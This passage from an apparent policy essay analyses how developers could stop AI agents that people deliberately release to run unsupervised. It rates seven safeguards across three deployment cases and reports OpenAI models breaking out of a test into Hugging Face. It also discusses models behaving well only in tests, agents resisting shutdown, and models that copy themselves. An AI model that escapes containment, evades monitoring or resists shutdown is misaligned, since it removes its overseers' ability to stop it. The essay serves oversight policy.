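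AI Lab Watch argues that testing a model's behaviour can't provide strong evidence that it isn't secretly working against its developer, because it could behave well in tests and act badly only on rare occasions. That objection is weaker for deliberate release because the agent needs no hidden motive. A tester can openly give it the same instruction as someone releasing it would, and see whether it complies. But the test should run for weeks, because a model that refuses on the first day might still carry on if its owner disappears on the twentieth.

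### Containment and control of the weights

Containment limits what an agent can reach, for example by isolating it from the internet or restricting its credentials. It can fail, as it did in 2026 when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. OpenAI then required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models, and redesigned its network controls so that one breach would not by itself open a path to the internet.

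The work included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra had not resumed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) concluded that containing autonomous models might now take substantial computing resources.

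A developer can justify this expense for its own laboratory, but it has little power to contain a customer's agent, because the customer runs the harness on her own server. The developer does control her access to the model, though, and could use that control to limit the agent's persistence, which is one of OpenAI's examples of containment. It could issue access keys that, like short-lived agent credentials, expire unless a verified person renews them.

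In the developer case, containment works together with security for the weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for strict limits on access to highly capable models, with strong authentication and possibly extra approvals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with frontier AI laws, adds encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people for unreleased weights. AI Lab Watch thinks it is impossible to judge a company's security from general principles like those in the 2025 framework. It would prefer outside audits, or a commitment to make the weights very hard to download, even for staff.

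An engineer doesn't need to take the weights, though, because he could run an agent that calls the model through the company's internal systems. Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools. Since August it has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, which should make a secret launch on that model much harder. In November it introduced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". This kind of control can't stop an agent once it runs on somebody else's computers.

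Withholding weights is the simplest of these measures. It keeps people from running that model on their own machines, but it also gives up the benefits of openness. It doesn't affect capable models that are already public, several of which can copy themselves.

The table compares the seven safeguards in the three test cases. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested all seven against deliberate release.

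| Safeguard | Hosted case | Open-weights case | Developer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Weak, because the work is harmless | Very weak, because the launcher can retrain the model | Weak, because internal versions may refuse less |
| Account checks | Identify the launcher but rarely stop her | None, because he has no account with the developer | None, because the engineer already has access |
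| Usage monitoring | Potentially strong, if the company looks for abandoned agents | None by the developer | Strong against a secret launch on company machines |
| Training to stay under oversight | Useful, especially against careless or curious launchers | Very weak after retraining | Useful if internal versions get the same training |
| Containment | Weak, apart from access keys that expire | None by the developer | Strong against an engineer, but management can lift it |
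| Securing weights | Little effect, because she doesn't need the weights | None after publication | Strong against an engineer, but not against management |
| Withholding weights | Keeps the agent from switching to its own copy of that model | Strong for that model, but other open models remain | None |

### Three ways to classify deliberate release

One view is that deliberate release is a kind of misuse. The best argument for this view is that a release happens only if a person chooses it, and people respond to rules, bans and penalties in a way that software doesn't. Developers also already have tools for dealing with misuse, including usage policies and the power to close accounts within hours. OpenAI's new Model Spec lends some support to this view. Its list of risks, as Mowshowitz summarises it, separates harmful instructions by users and developers from failures that originate with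 the model, and telling an AI to resist shutdown when releasing it would count as a harmful instruction.

AI Lab Watch considers misuse of hosted models in biology, chemistry and hacking relatively low-stakes, because a company would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse and could then withdraw the model. The same may be true of released agents, but only if the company recognises them as a problem. A misuse team that looks for harmful aims could watch the translation agent for a year and find nothing wrong.

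Treating deliberate release as an autonomy problem means that nobody has to find a harmful aim. Everyone except the launcher is concerned with whether somebody can stop the agent, and this doesn't depend on whether it escaped or its owner forgot it or released it on purpose. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* takes roughly this view, because it counts resistance to oversight as active loss of control even if someone instructed the system to resist.

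OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also supports it in part. Like the EU's Code of Practice, it defines loss of control by its outcome, and it lists acquiring resources "against active countermeasures" as an example of an ability in the highest risk tier. But it traces the risk to misalignment, deception and self-improvement, all of which concern the model. It also describes models in that tier as better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, though a much weaker model could run a small translation business.

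The main weakness of the autonomy view is that, in practice, most autonomy safeguards need a cooperative deployer to operate them. In a deliberate release, the deployer wants the agent to run unsupervised, so a developer that relied on containment and human approval would be relying on that same deployer to apply them.

The remaining view is that a developer needs protection against both misuse and autonomy, at different moments. Before the launch, it has to deal with a person who is about to give up control, and afterwards with an agent whose owner may be unreachable, regretful or no longer interested. OpenAI accepts the need for both for models with Critical capabilities, where its approach has to withstand malicious actors, inside or outside the company, as well as misalignment.

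Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt analyse misuse and oversight as separate challenges, but their criticism of the EU AI Act supports protection at both moments. In their view, the Act assumes that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that everyone's role is clear. Neither assumption is safe for agents. They add that occasional checks don't give regulators the tools to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. A check at launch has the same limitation if a company never repeats it.

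The obvious objection is that honest customers would face questions before and during their agents' work. Two vague duties may also be no better than one. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from misuse and from misalignment without specifying how much assurance would be enough. A misuse team and an alignment team could each assume that abandoned agents were the other's job.

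Requiring both is still the best of the three approaches for the hosted case, provided that the company changes what it looks for. The tools it controls are the accounts, usage rules and monitoring it built against misuse. It should use them to answer the autonomy question of whether a responsible person can still stop the agent. The company can ask this before a customer starts a long-running agent and again while the agent runs. If nobody can show that they can stop the agent, the company can suspend it without proving that anyone meant harm.
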